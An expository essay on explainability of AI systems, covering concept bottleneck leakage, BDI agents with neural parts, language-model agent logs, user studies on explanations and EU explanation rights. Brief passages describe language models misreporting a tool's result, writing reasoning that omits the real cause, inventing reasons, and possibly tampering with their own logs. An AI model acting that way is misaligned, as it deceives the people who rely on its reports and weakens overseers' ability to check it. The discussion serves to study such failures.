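Concept bottleneck models try to make predictions from images more readable by passing them through concepts that people have named. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines them by two steps:

ĉ = g(x)
ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the image, g is a neural network that scores each concept, and f predicts the outcome ŷ from the scores ĉ.

Suppose the child photographs lunch so that the assistant can estimate how long the meal will keep her glucose up. The network g scores the photo for "bread or pasta", "sugary drink" and "plate mostly finished", and f combines these scores in a weighted sum that the nurse can read. If g gives a diet cola a "sugary drink" score of 0.9, a parent can change the score to 0, and the program will recalculate the estimate. The network g is still a black box, so the readable part of the explanation starts with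 the concept scores.

A concept score can also carry information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call leakage. Suppose sugary drinks score 0.97 in photos taken in the school canteen and 0.93 in photos taken at home. Both scores mean that a sugary drink is probably there, but if canteen portions are smaller, f can use the difference to improve its prediction. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model's score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict that the person in the picture is male. Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the predictions worse. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that when a score has leakage, people can no longer read it as the probability that the concept is present.

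Formally, concept i leaks information about the outcome if

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, Cᵢ is the true label for the concept, Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it, and Y is the outcome. Rounding every score to 0 or 1, as in the "hard" models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes, would remove the difference between 0.93 and 0.97. This weakens leakage but does not eliminate it.

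*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether a model relies only on the meaning of its concepts. The researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels are unrelated to the images, and retrain the model. If it relies only on the concepts' meaning, it should then do no better than chance, which is 10% on a dataset with ten classes. The paper's own model passed, while an earlier one leaked a lot of other information about the images through its continuous concept scores.

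*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable because a list of concepts is rarely complete. A strict model with only 22 named concepts identified bird species correctly 48% of the time. A model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73%, and correcting its concepts still improved its predictions. For each species, about four of the five largest weights in this model matched those in the strict model, roughly the same overlap as between two strict models.

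This is a good argument for using such models, but it also shows what their explanations omit. The extra 25 points of accuracy have to come from information outside the named concepts, so for many birds, an explanation that cites only wing colour and size leaves out whatever determined the answer. It may be faithful as a partial explanation, if the designers present it as one.

### Reasons that a readable model lacks

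If the child asks why the tree's limit is 5.1, the answer is that this cut-off gave the best score on the team's records. That fully explains how the number got into the program, but there was never a medical reason for choosing it. The nurse did have a reason for choosing 5.0 in the rule-based assistant, although nobody recorded it. *FlagGAM* (2026) warns that rules learned from data may reflect bias or faulty measurement, and that nobody should treat them as causal or diagnostic thresholds until experts have checked them. For example, if the sensors used for the records read slightly high, 5.1 could be wrong for a child with a different sensor.

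The tree also doesn't show how the team weighted different errors, which depends on what the assistant is for. Its score counted a missed hypo and an unnecessary snack as equally bad. If the team counted a missed hypo as ten times worse, the same records would favour advising the child to eat whenever glucose is below 5.1, with or without sport.

### Following an explanation into a network

A BDI agent can store the purpose and leave the prediction to a learned model. Suppose the child wears a sensor that measures glucose every five minutes. A neural network takes the last two hours of readings and estimates the probability that glucose is falling. When the estimate exceeds 0.70, code adds "glucose is falling" to the agent's beliefs. The agent then displays, "I advised a snack because I believed your glucose was falling."

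An engineer can trace this explanation back step by step:

1. The agent selected the snack plan to serve its goal of preventing a hypo.
2. The plan's condition required the belief that glucose was falling, and the agent had stored that belief.
3. The agent had stored it because the network's estimate was 0.83, above the cut-off of 0.70.
4. The network's estimate was 0.83 because of some combination of readings and parameters that nobody can put into words.

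An explanation that cites the goal and the belief is faithful, because the interpreter used both. The cut-off is also recorded. To explain the network's output, the engineer can only estimate which readings influenced it, and this estimate has all the difficulties of feature attribution.

The sentence on the screen can be true even if the child's glucose was not falling. If the child was lying on the sensor and this lowered its readings, the agent still believed the glucose was falling, but "I believed" doesn't indicate why. The belief also doesn't record how confident the network was, since estimates of 0.71 and 0.99 produce the same belief. Storing the estimate with the belief would preserve that information. If a readable model replaced the network, the explanation would also include the reason for the belief, such as a fall of 0.8 mmol/L in the last 20 minutes.

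Nolle, Stahl and El-Mihoub, in *On Explanations for Hybrid Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish this sequential arrangement from systems whose parts work in parallel and systems in which one part is embedded in another. They propose a component that merges the parts' explanations into one. They leave open where an embedded part's explanations should go. The main program may run such a part many times. If the diabetes agent consulted the network about 50 possible snacks before choosing one, a parent would not want an explanation for each.

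### Three proposals for mixed systems

The perceptual-cognitive explanation framework (PeCoX) treats the network and the agent as two layers that need different explanations. Explanations from the cognitive layer cite goals, beliefs and emotions, and PeCoX's developers applied some of these ideas in the PAL project. The perceptual layer adds a confidence measure and identifies the alternative the user has in mind, so the explanation can answer "why this rather than that?"

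The confidence measure compares the new case with similar past cases and checks how often the network was right about them. It needs only the network's inputs, outputs and later feedback. The diabetes assistant could then add, "I've been right on about eight out of ten afternoons like this one." This would help a parent decide whether to trust the belief, but it doesn't explain why the network produced it.

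PeCoX's developers have tested parts of the framework separately. In a study of systems that hold a ship in position, users found the confidence measure relatively easy to understand but didn't always prefer it. They understood it well enough to notice its weaknesses, but assumed more complicated measures had good qualities. The studies with children and parents tested goals and beliefs from the cognitive layer. These results do not show that people can follow an explanation from one layer into the other.

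Winikoff's *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* addresses that step. It proposes an architecture in which every component has its own explainer and recorder. (He calls the recorder a "black box", as in an aircraft, which is almost the opposite of the usual meaning in AI.) The user sees a single interface, and an answer can include a reference to another component so that the interface can send the next question there.

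In his opening scenario, a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian. The car first explains that it could not stop because another car was close behind, and that it could not carry out another manoeuvre. The investigator asks more about the manoeuvre and eventually learns that the image-processing component did not recognise the pedestrian as human because of the packages they were carrying. In the diabetes case, the agent's explainer would answer the first "Why?" and the network's explainer would answer "Why did you believe that?"

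Winikoff has not built the system, and the accident is invented. He leaves several questions open, including which component should supply the explanation when several contributed to a decision, and how much each recorder has to store. The scenario also assumes that the image component's explainer can identify the packages as the cause. Doing this for a neural network may be the hardest part of the design.

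Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues go further in practice in *Explaining Explaining*, with agents that use explicit knowledge to interpret what they perceive, reason and make decisions, and machine learning to recognise objects and control movement. In a simulation, a drone and a ground vehicle search an apartment for keys that its occupant, Danny, has lost. The ground vehicle needs the missing object's type, appearance and last known location before it can start its search plan. Danny has given only the type, so the vehicle requests the other two.

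On-screen panels show how the robots interpreted the request, their agenda and their "thoughts", which are English versions of reasoning steps in a formal language. An observer can see that the vehicle asked for a description because a condition of its plan was not met. The panels do not show what the learned parts do, such as how the robots move through a room. Nirenburg and colleagues think this is acceptable because users do not need such things explained.

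That is reasonable for the movement of a wheel, but not for every learned part. If the drone flew over the keys and its vision software failed to recognise them, Danny would want to know why. The panels could show him what the drone had identified, but not why it had missed the keys. The same problem arises with the belief that glucose is falling, which comes from a learned component and is what a parent is most likely to question. The demonstration shows that such panels can work in a simulated task, but Nirenburg and colleagues report no test of whether users understand the panels or trust the robots more.

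### Language models inside BDI agents

Language models can fill several roles in a BDI agent, with different effects on its explanations.

A model could turn conversation into beliefs. If the child types "I only had half my sandwich", the model might store the belief that lunch was small. The agent can faithfully cite this belief, and the log can keep the child's words beside it so a parent can compare the two. This makes the model's contribution easier to check than the glucose network's, because that network's input is a series of readings.

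The model could also write the agent's plans. If it writes them in advance in the agent's programming language, the nurse can review them, and the interpreter will run them like any others. The trace will show which plan the agent used and which condition it checked, but not why the model included a particular step.

A third option is for the model to reword the log in friendly language for the child. The agent's decision would still be traceable, but the model might add a sensible-sounding reason that isn't in the log. This would violate Yan and colleagues' consistency requirement, but someone would have to compare the model's sentences with the log to catch it.

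### What the log of a language-model agent establishes

Many current agents have no BDI interpreter. An ordinary program runs a language model in a loop. When the model writes a request to use a tool, such as a calendar, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The log of a diabetes agent built this way might contain these entries:

- **15:20:** The model writes a plan to check glucose, check the calendar and then advise the child.
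- **15:20:** The program reads the sensor, which returns 4.6.
- **15:21:** The program opens the calendar, which returns football at 16:00.
- **15:21:** The model writes that a snack will prevent a hypo.
- **15:21:** The program sends "Eat something before you play."

If the program keeps the log, the log can show what each tool returned and when, and which message the child received. A parent who thinks the sensor read 6.4 can check the log. It also shows that the reading was in the text the model received, but not that the model used it.

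Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a tool to return 492, but the model reported its own answer, 491. If the tool had also returned 491, someone reading the log would have had reason to think the answer came from the tool.

Engineers can test whether the model used a result by replaying the log. They restore the text from before the sensor reading, supply 7.5 instead of 4.6 and let the agent continue. Because the model's output is partly random, they need to repeat both versions many times. If the agent nearly always recommends a snack at 4.6 and almost never at 7.5, the reading affected the recommendation. Winikoff mentions recorders that let engineers rewind a system to an earlier point without storing a complete trace. For a language-model agent, the recorder would need to save the exact text, the model version and the settings for choosing words.

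Replaying a model's actions doesn't reveal its goal. In Arghal and colleagues' grid experiments, replays could show how often the model picked up the useless key, but not why.

The written plan resembles a BDI agent's intention but may not control the agent's actions in the same way. A BDI interpreter carries out the steps of a plan, whereas a language model receives its plan as more text and can ignore it. Tests with hints have also shown that a model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer. The designers could have the program reject any tool request that is not part of the current step, which would give the plan more control. The plan would then explain why the agent could not, for example, message a parent before checking the glucose, but not why the model had put the steps in that order.

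The same test applies to the layer of cognitive concepts that Yan and colleagues suggested in 2026 for agents that run on language models. Suppose the model writes a list of the agent's beliefs after each step, and the program displays it. If nothing else uses the list, deleting "lunch was small" will change only the display. If the program instead clears the earlier conversation and gives the model only the list, deleting that entry may change the agent's advice. If it does, an explanation can cite the belief as a cause, even though its effect inside the model remains unknown.

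The log is also only as reliable as the program that writes it. A BDI agent's plans usually can't edit its log, but a language-model agent with general access to files might be able to. Winikoff lists tamper-proof recording among the unsolved problems and suggests encryption or separate hardware. At a minimum, the surrounding program should write the log somewhere the model can't access, and mark which entries are tool results and which are text the model generated.

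## What people can do with each kind of explanation

People usually want an explanation so they can do something with it, and different uses call for different kinds of explanation. *What goes into an explanation?*, by the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, matches six types of explanation with purposes such as challenging a decision or changing one's behaviour to get a better result next time. People also use explanations to predict what a system will do, catch its mistakes and judge whether they accept its aims.

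Suppose a football club lets children with diabetes play only when the assistant gives no warning. A girl has a reading of 4.6 shortly before kick-off and the assistant advises eating, so the coach leaves her out.

If her parents want to predict when this will happen again, a short rule helps most: she cannot play if her glucose is below 5.0 and kick-off is less than an hour away. Knowing that the assistant aims to prevent a hypo helps less, because they would have to guess how cautious it is. Zerilli argued that an explanation can support prediction without describing how the system works, as long as it keeps matching what the system does.

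To catch a mistake, the parents need an explanation they can compare with what they already know. Seeing the assistant's belief about her glucose helps if the reading is two hours old, and seeing the rule helps if a programmer typed 50 instead of 5.0. Faithfulness matters most for this task, because an explanation that leaves out the faulty step makes bad advice look sound.

The parents need more information to contest the decision. If the reading was correct, they have to argue that the rule is wrong for their daughter, so they need to know the justification for the rule. They also need to know who can overrule the assistant. The ICO calls this last kind of information a responsibility explanation, and nobody could find it by inspecting the program.

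If the girl only wants to play next week, she needs to know what would change the result. She can learn that from "With a reading of 5.0 you could have played", although she also needs medical advice on how to reach that reading safely. A counterfactual about her age wouldn't help her, but her parents might use it to argue that the system is unfair.

The parents may also think that the club is too cautious. To judge this, they need to know how the designers weighed a hypo against a missed match. Knowing that the assistant aims to prevent hypos isn't enough, since the parents share that aim. A BDI agent could store the weighting as a preference. In the reinforcement-learning version described earlier, the weighting is in the rewards, which are −20 points for a hypo and 7 for a postponed match.

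### Which questions each system can answer

The table below shows how these questions can be answered for each main kind of system. "By design" means the system's own rules, records or structure supply the answer. "If recorded" means designers can build the system to record the answer, but it can run without doing so. "Post hoc" means a separate method can investigate the system afterwards.

| Question | Written rules | BDI agent | Small decision tree | Neural risk model | Reinforcement-learning agent | Language model |
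|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered? | By design | By design | By design | Post hoc | Post hoc | Post hoc |
| Which rule applied? | By design | By design | By design | Unavailable | Unavailable | Post hoc, rarely |
| Why is the rule right? | If recorded | If recorded | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| What was it trying to achieve? | If recorded | By design | Unavailable | Unavailable | Post hoc | Post hoc |
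| What did it take to be true? | By design | By design | By design | Post hoc | If recorded | Post hoc |
| What would change the result? | By design | By design | By design | Post hoc | Post hoc | Post hoc |

The table includes only answers that have some connection to the system. A language model could write a sensible justification for the advice any of these systems gives, including its own, but that would be a separate argument for the advice.

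The post-hoc methods differ greatly in quality. An engineer who enters 6.5 instead of 4.6 and reruns the risk model learns exactly what the model does with 6.5. A probe gives weaker evidence of what a network represented as true. "Post hoc, rarely" refers to cases like the sum of 36 and 59, where researchers traced the method a language model used. Nobody can do this for most replies.

The row on why a rule is right has the fewest answers, but people need this explanation when they contest a decision based on correct data. All of these systems can work without containing a justification.

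### Seven kinds of explanation for the same answers

The table shows which explanations a system can give, but people may not be able to use them. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) compared seven kinds of explanation in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 286 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them 14 multiple-choice questions about the preferences, plans or past actions of imaginary people. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question. One group saw only the suggestions, and every other group also saw one kind of explanation.

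Afterwards, participants rated 30 statements such as "I understood the agent's reasoning" from 1 to 7, which gave a total between 30 and 210 for how explainable they found the agent. A separate questionnaire measured trust.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Explainability | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The second most likely answer and what would have led to it | 177 | 64.7 |
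| Past cases | Three similar scenarios and their answers | 172 | 66.2 |
| Sentence | The most relevant feature, in words | 170 | 63.5 |
| Feature importance | A relevance score for each feature | 167 | 61.8 |
| Expert votes | The percentage of experts who chose each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | A flow chart with three true-or-false checks | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | Only the suggestion | 158 | 63.1 |
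| Probabilities | A probability for each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

Probabilities scored significantly lower than every other explanation, and counterfactuals scored significantly higher than no explanation. But the kind of explanation had no significant effect on trust, accuracy, time taken or how often people accepted the suggestions. The group without explanations gave a higher average trust score than four of the seven groups with explanations.

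With about 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the ratings clearly did not match how well people answered. A designer who chose an explanation by its questionnaire score would have had no evidence that it helped anyone answer correctly.

People who found the agent more explainable answered slightly more questions correctly (ρ = 0.15). Participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question and filled in the questionnaire at the end, so doing well may have led them to rate the agent more highly, rather than the reverse.

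### When the advice is wrong

Five of the 14 suggestions in this experiment were wrong, and the explanations supported the wrong answers. Neither the kind of explanation nor the explainability score affected how often people accepted this bad advice. Silva and colleagues conclude that better explanations alone won't stop people from relying too much on automated advice. They say this generalises earlier work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which they describe as finding that people were more likely to agree with a tool that gave an explanation, even when it was wrong. Their own experiment did not find that explanations increased agreement.

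The questions needed mostly common sense, so participants could often judge an answer without the explanation. They also knew from the practice round that the agent could be wrong. Ye and Johnson's auditors worked on problems whose answers are hard to check, and explanations did make the advice more acceptable to them. Both results could be right. A parent can see that the assistant has the wrong day for football, but she may have no way to check a predicted fall in glucose on her own.

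The experiment also does not show whether faithful explanations help people catch errors. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, and no model produced the answers, so there was no faulty reasoning for an explanation to reveal. Every wrong answer came with a reason that fitted it, which made the explanations closer to the reconstructed argument for eating than to the rule trace containing "4.6 is below 50". To test whether faithfulness helps, researchers would need a real system with faults, and would compare the errors people notice when they read the trace with those they notice when they read the argument.

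In *Influence of prior and task-generated emotions on XAI explanation retention and understanding*, Richter, Schütze and colleagues analysed data from 43 people who heard an on-screen agent explain how their questionnaire answers affected its estimate of their appetite for risk. The agent told some people, for example, that their left-leaning politics made them presumably less fond of risk. A programming error gave most participants a wrong explanation for one of their answers. Some of them remarked on the mistake, but some also objected to correct explanations. A user's objection is therefore a reason to check an explanation, but a lack of objections does not prove that the explanation is right.

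Before the session, the researchers asked participants to recall either a frightening or a happy event. Overall, this did not affect how well they understood the explanations. But when participants thought an explanation was wrong, those who had recalled a frightening event understood it less well. The study is too small to be conclusive, but the finding matters for a diabetes assistant because a family is most likely to be frightened when a mistake would be dangerous.

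### Understanding a teammate without working better together

*I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave* (Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations in shared work rather than in a quiz with an adviser. People worked with two software agents on simulated emergencies, one on a damaged ship and one among collapsed buildings. Team members could ask each other to take over a job. On the ship, an agent refused if the member asking was better at the job, if the job was too far away or if the agent already had too much to do. The agents gave reasons with their requests and replies in one version but not in the other. The analysis covered 36 people, who each did one emergency with each version.

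Afterwards, participants predicted what the agents would do in new situations and said why. They averaged 0.74 out of 1 after working with the explaining agents and 0.59 after working with the silent ones (p = .030). With the explaining agents, they also gave more valid reasons (an average of 7.67, compared with 4.67) and mentioned workload about twice as often.

This gain is weaker evidence of better prediction than it seems. On each question, participants earned one point for a correct prediction and up to three for correct reasons. The explaining agents gave such reasons throughout the task, so participants could have raised their scores by repeating what they had read. They did no better at choosing the right agent for a job or the right job for an agent.

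The paper reports that explanations did not improve the team's performance, but it bases this on participants' own ratings of how smoothly the team worked, which were about the same in both versions. These ratings do not show whether the teams finished sooner. Participants valued the explanations, rating them 3.66 out of 5. The effect of explanations on effort is unclear, because the statistical table lists it as significant (p = .012) while the text calls the difference non-significant.

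In a larger study, *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) measured moves and time for 279 people who played a game with a program called the fetcher. The player walks to one of four stations, and the fetcher has to bring the right tool there without being told which station it is. Whenever the player steps away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales all four. It treats a station as the goal once that station's probability passes 0.95.

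One group of players always saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, a second could see them by pressing a button, and a third never saw them. Dazeley and colleagues call this information a social explanation because it describes the agent's model of someone else's mind. The groups did not differ significantly in number of moves (p = .965), time taken (p = .928) or satisfaction scores (p = .11).

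According to the paper's full title, sharing these beliefs "boosts collaboration perception, not performance". The evidence for better perception comes from open-ended answers, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and the first author checked. Among players who never saw the fetcher's beliefs, 36% expressed confusion about the fetcher, and among those who always saw them, 49% described trying to influence it. This is thin evidence that players felt a benefit, since the satisfaction scores did not differ. Amitai and colleagues cite two stronger examples, by Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues and by Le Guillou and colleagues, in which agents that communicated their intentions gained people's trust without improving the team's results.

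An explanation can improve performance only if it leads somebody to choose differently, which may account for these results. The players already knew where they were going and could watch the fetcher move, so learning its beliefs gave them little reason to take a different step. Schadd's participants could also see the other team members throughout. A child who is told "Your last reading was two hours ago" may take a new one, but a child who was about to eat anyway will eat whether or not she hears "I want to keep you from going low", even if she likes hearing it.

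### A duty to describe what was "actually applied"

Some people have a legal right to an explanation, and courts have to decide what counts as a good enough one. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes an Austrian case in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She objected because her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another court, which had to enforce this decision, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to do in practice.

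The Court answered on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, a complex formula, an algorithm or a detailed list of steps would not comply. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrets must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

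The words "actually applied" in effect require the account to be faithful, which rules out an argument that somebody constructs afterwards to make the refusal look reasonable. The account must also be concise and intelligible, so a raw log or a printout of parameters would not qualify either.

A rule trace or one row of a decision tree could meet both requirements, once someone puts it in plain language: "You missed two payments last year, and we refuse applicants who missed more than one." A BDI agent's beliefs and plan conditions could do the same. The agent's goal would add little, because the customer already knows what a credit check is for.

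Feature attributions are riskier. If the company used the conditional version of SHAP, it might tell the customer that her postcode counted against her even though the model never used it. The marginal version avoids this error, but few customers would understand a list of numbers without help.

Counterfactuals look like the best option for a black box, given the Court's suggestion. The company can check one by running the model again, and the customer can understand it. But several changes might each have reversed the refusal, and the company decides which to mention, so it could pick the one that is hardest to dispute.

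If a language model had made the decision, the model's own explanation would not be enough, as the experiments with hints showed. The company would have to change the facts the model cited, run the model repeatedly and confirm that those facts affected the result.

None of this clearly obliges a company to say why its principles are right. The customer could learn that two missed payments led to the refusal without learning why the company set the limit at one. The consumer organisation BEUC reads the judgment more broadly in its 2026 position paper, *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*. It says an explanation must be detailed enough for people to exercise their other rights, including the right to complain. On that reading, a customer who wants to challenge the limit has a reasonable claim to its justification too.

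### Article 86 of the AI Act

Under *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, people have a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, which lists uses in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

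Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. BEUC concludes that it does not apply when the GDPR's right does. Article 86 should therefore matter most when a person makes the final decision with a system's help, since the GDPR's rules mainly cover fully automated decisions.

Article 86 may have little practical effect before December 2027. The Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But Article 86 depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those rules and some other parts of the Act just before August 2026. The classification rules will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The recitals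 on EUR-Lex give the delayed availability of standards and national authorities as the reason for the postponement. The conclusion about Article 86 is an inference from these dates, and a court could read the provisions differently.

The football club's decision would probably fall outside Annex III. A health insurer that used the diabetes network to set a family's premium could fall within it. Suppose the network gives a risk of 0.80, and an employee then raises the premium. The insurer could explain the main elements of the decision by citing the inputs that most influenced the network, with the same cautions as before, and any reasons the employee added. The duty falls on the insurer even if it bought the network from another company. If the seller keeps the model secret, the insurer may be able to run it but not inspect it, and could then use only methods that work from inputs and outputs.

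The employee may have copied the network's estimate without thinking, or may have treated it as one of five considerations. Neither a rule trace nor a stored goal would show which, because that depends on how the insurer works. The insurer can explain the system's role in the procedure only if it keeps records of what its staff saw and did.

BEUC hopes that explanations will also reveal when a system used biased data or nobody validated it properly, but an explanation of a single decision will rarely do this. If the diabetes network was trained on records that included few girls, its attributions for one girl could still look normal. The ICO distinguishes explanations of an outcome from explanations of the process, which include where the training data came from, whether it was representative and how the developers tested the model. The family would need a process explanation to find out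 that the records included few girls.
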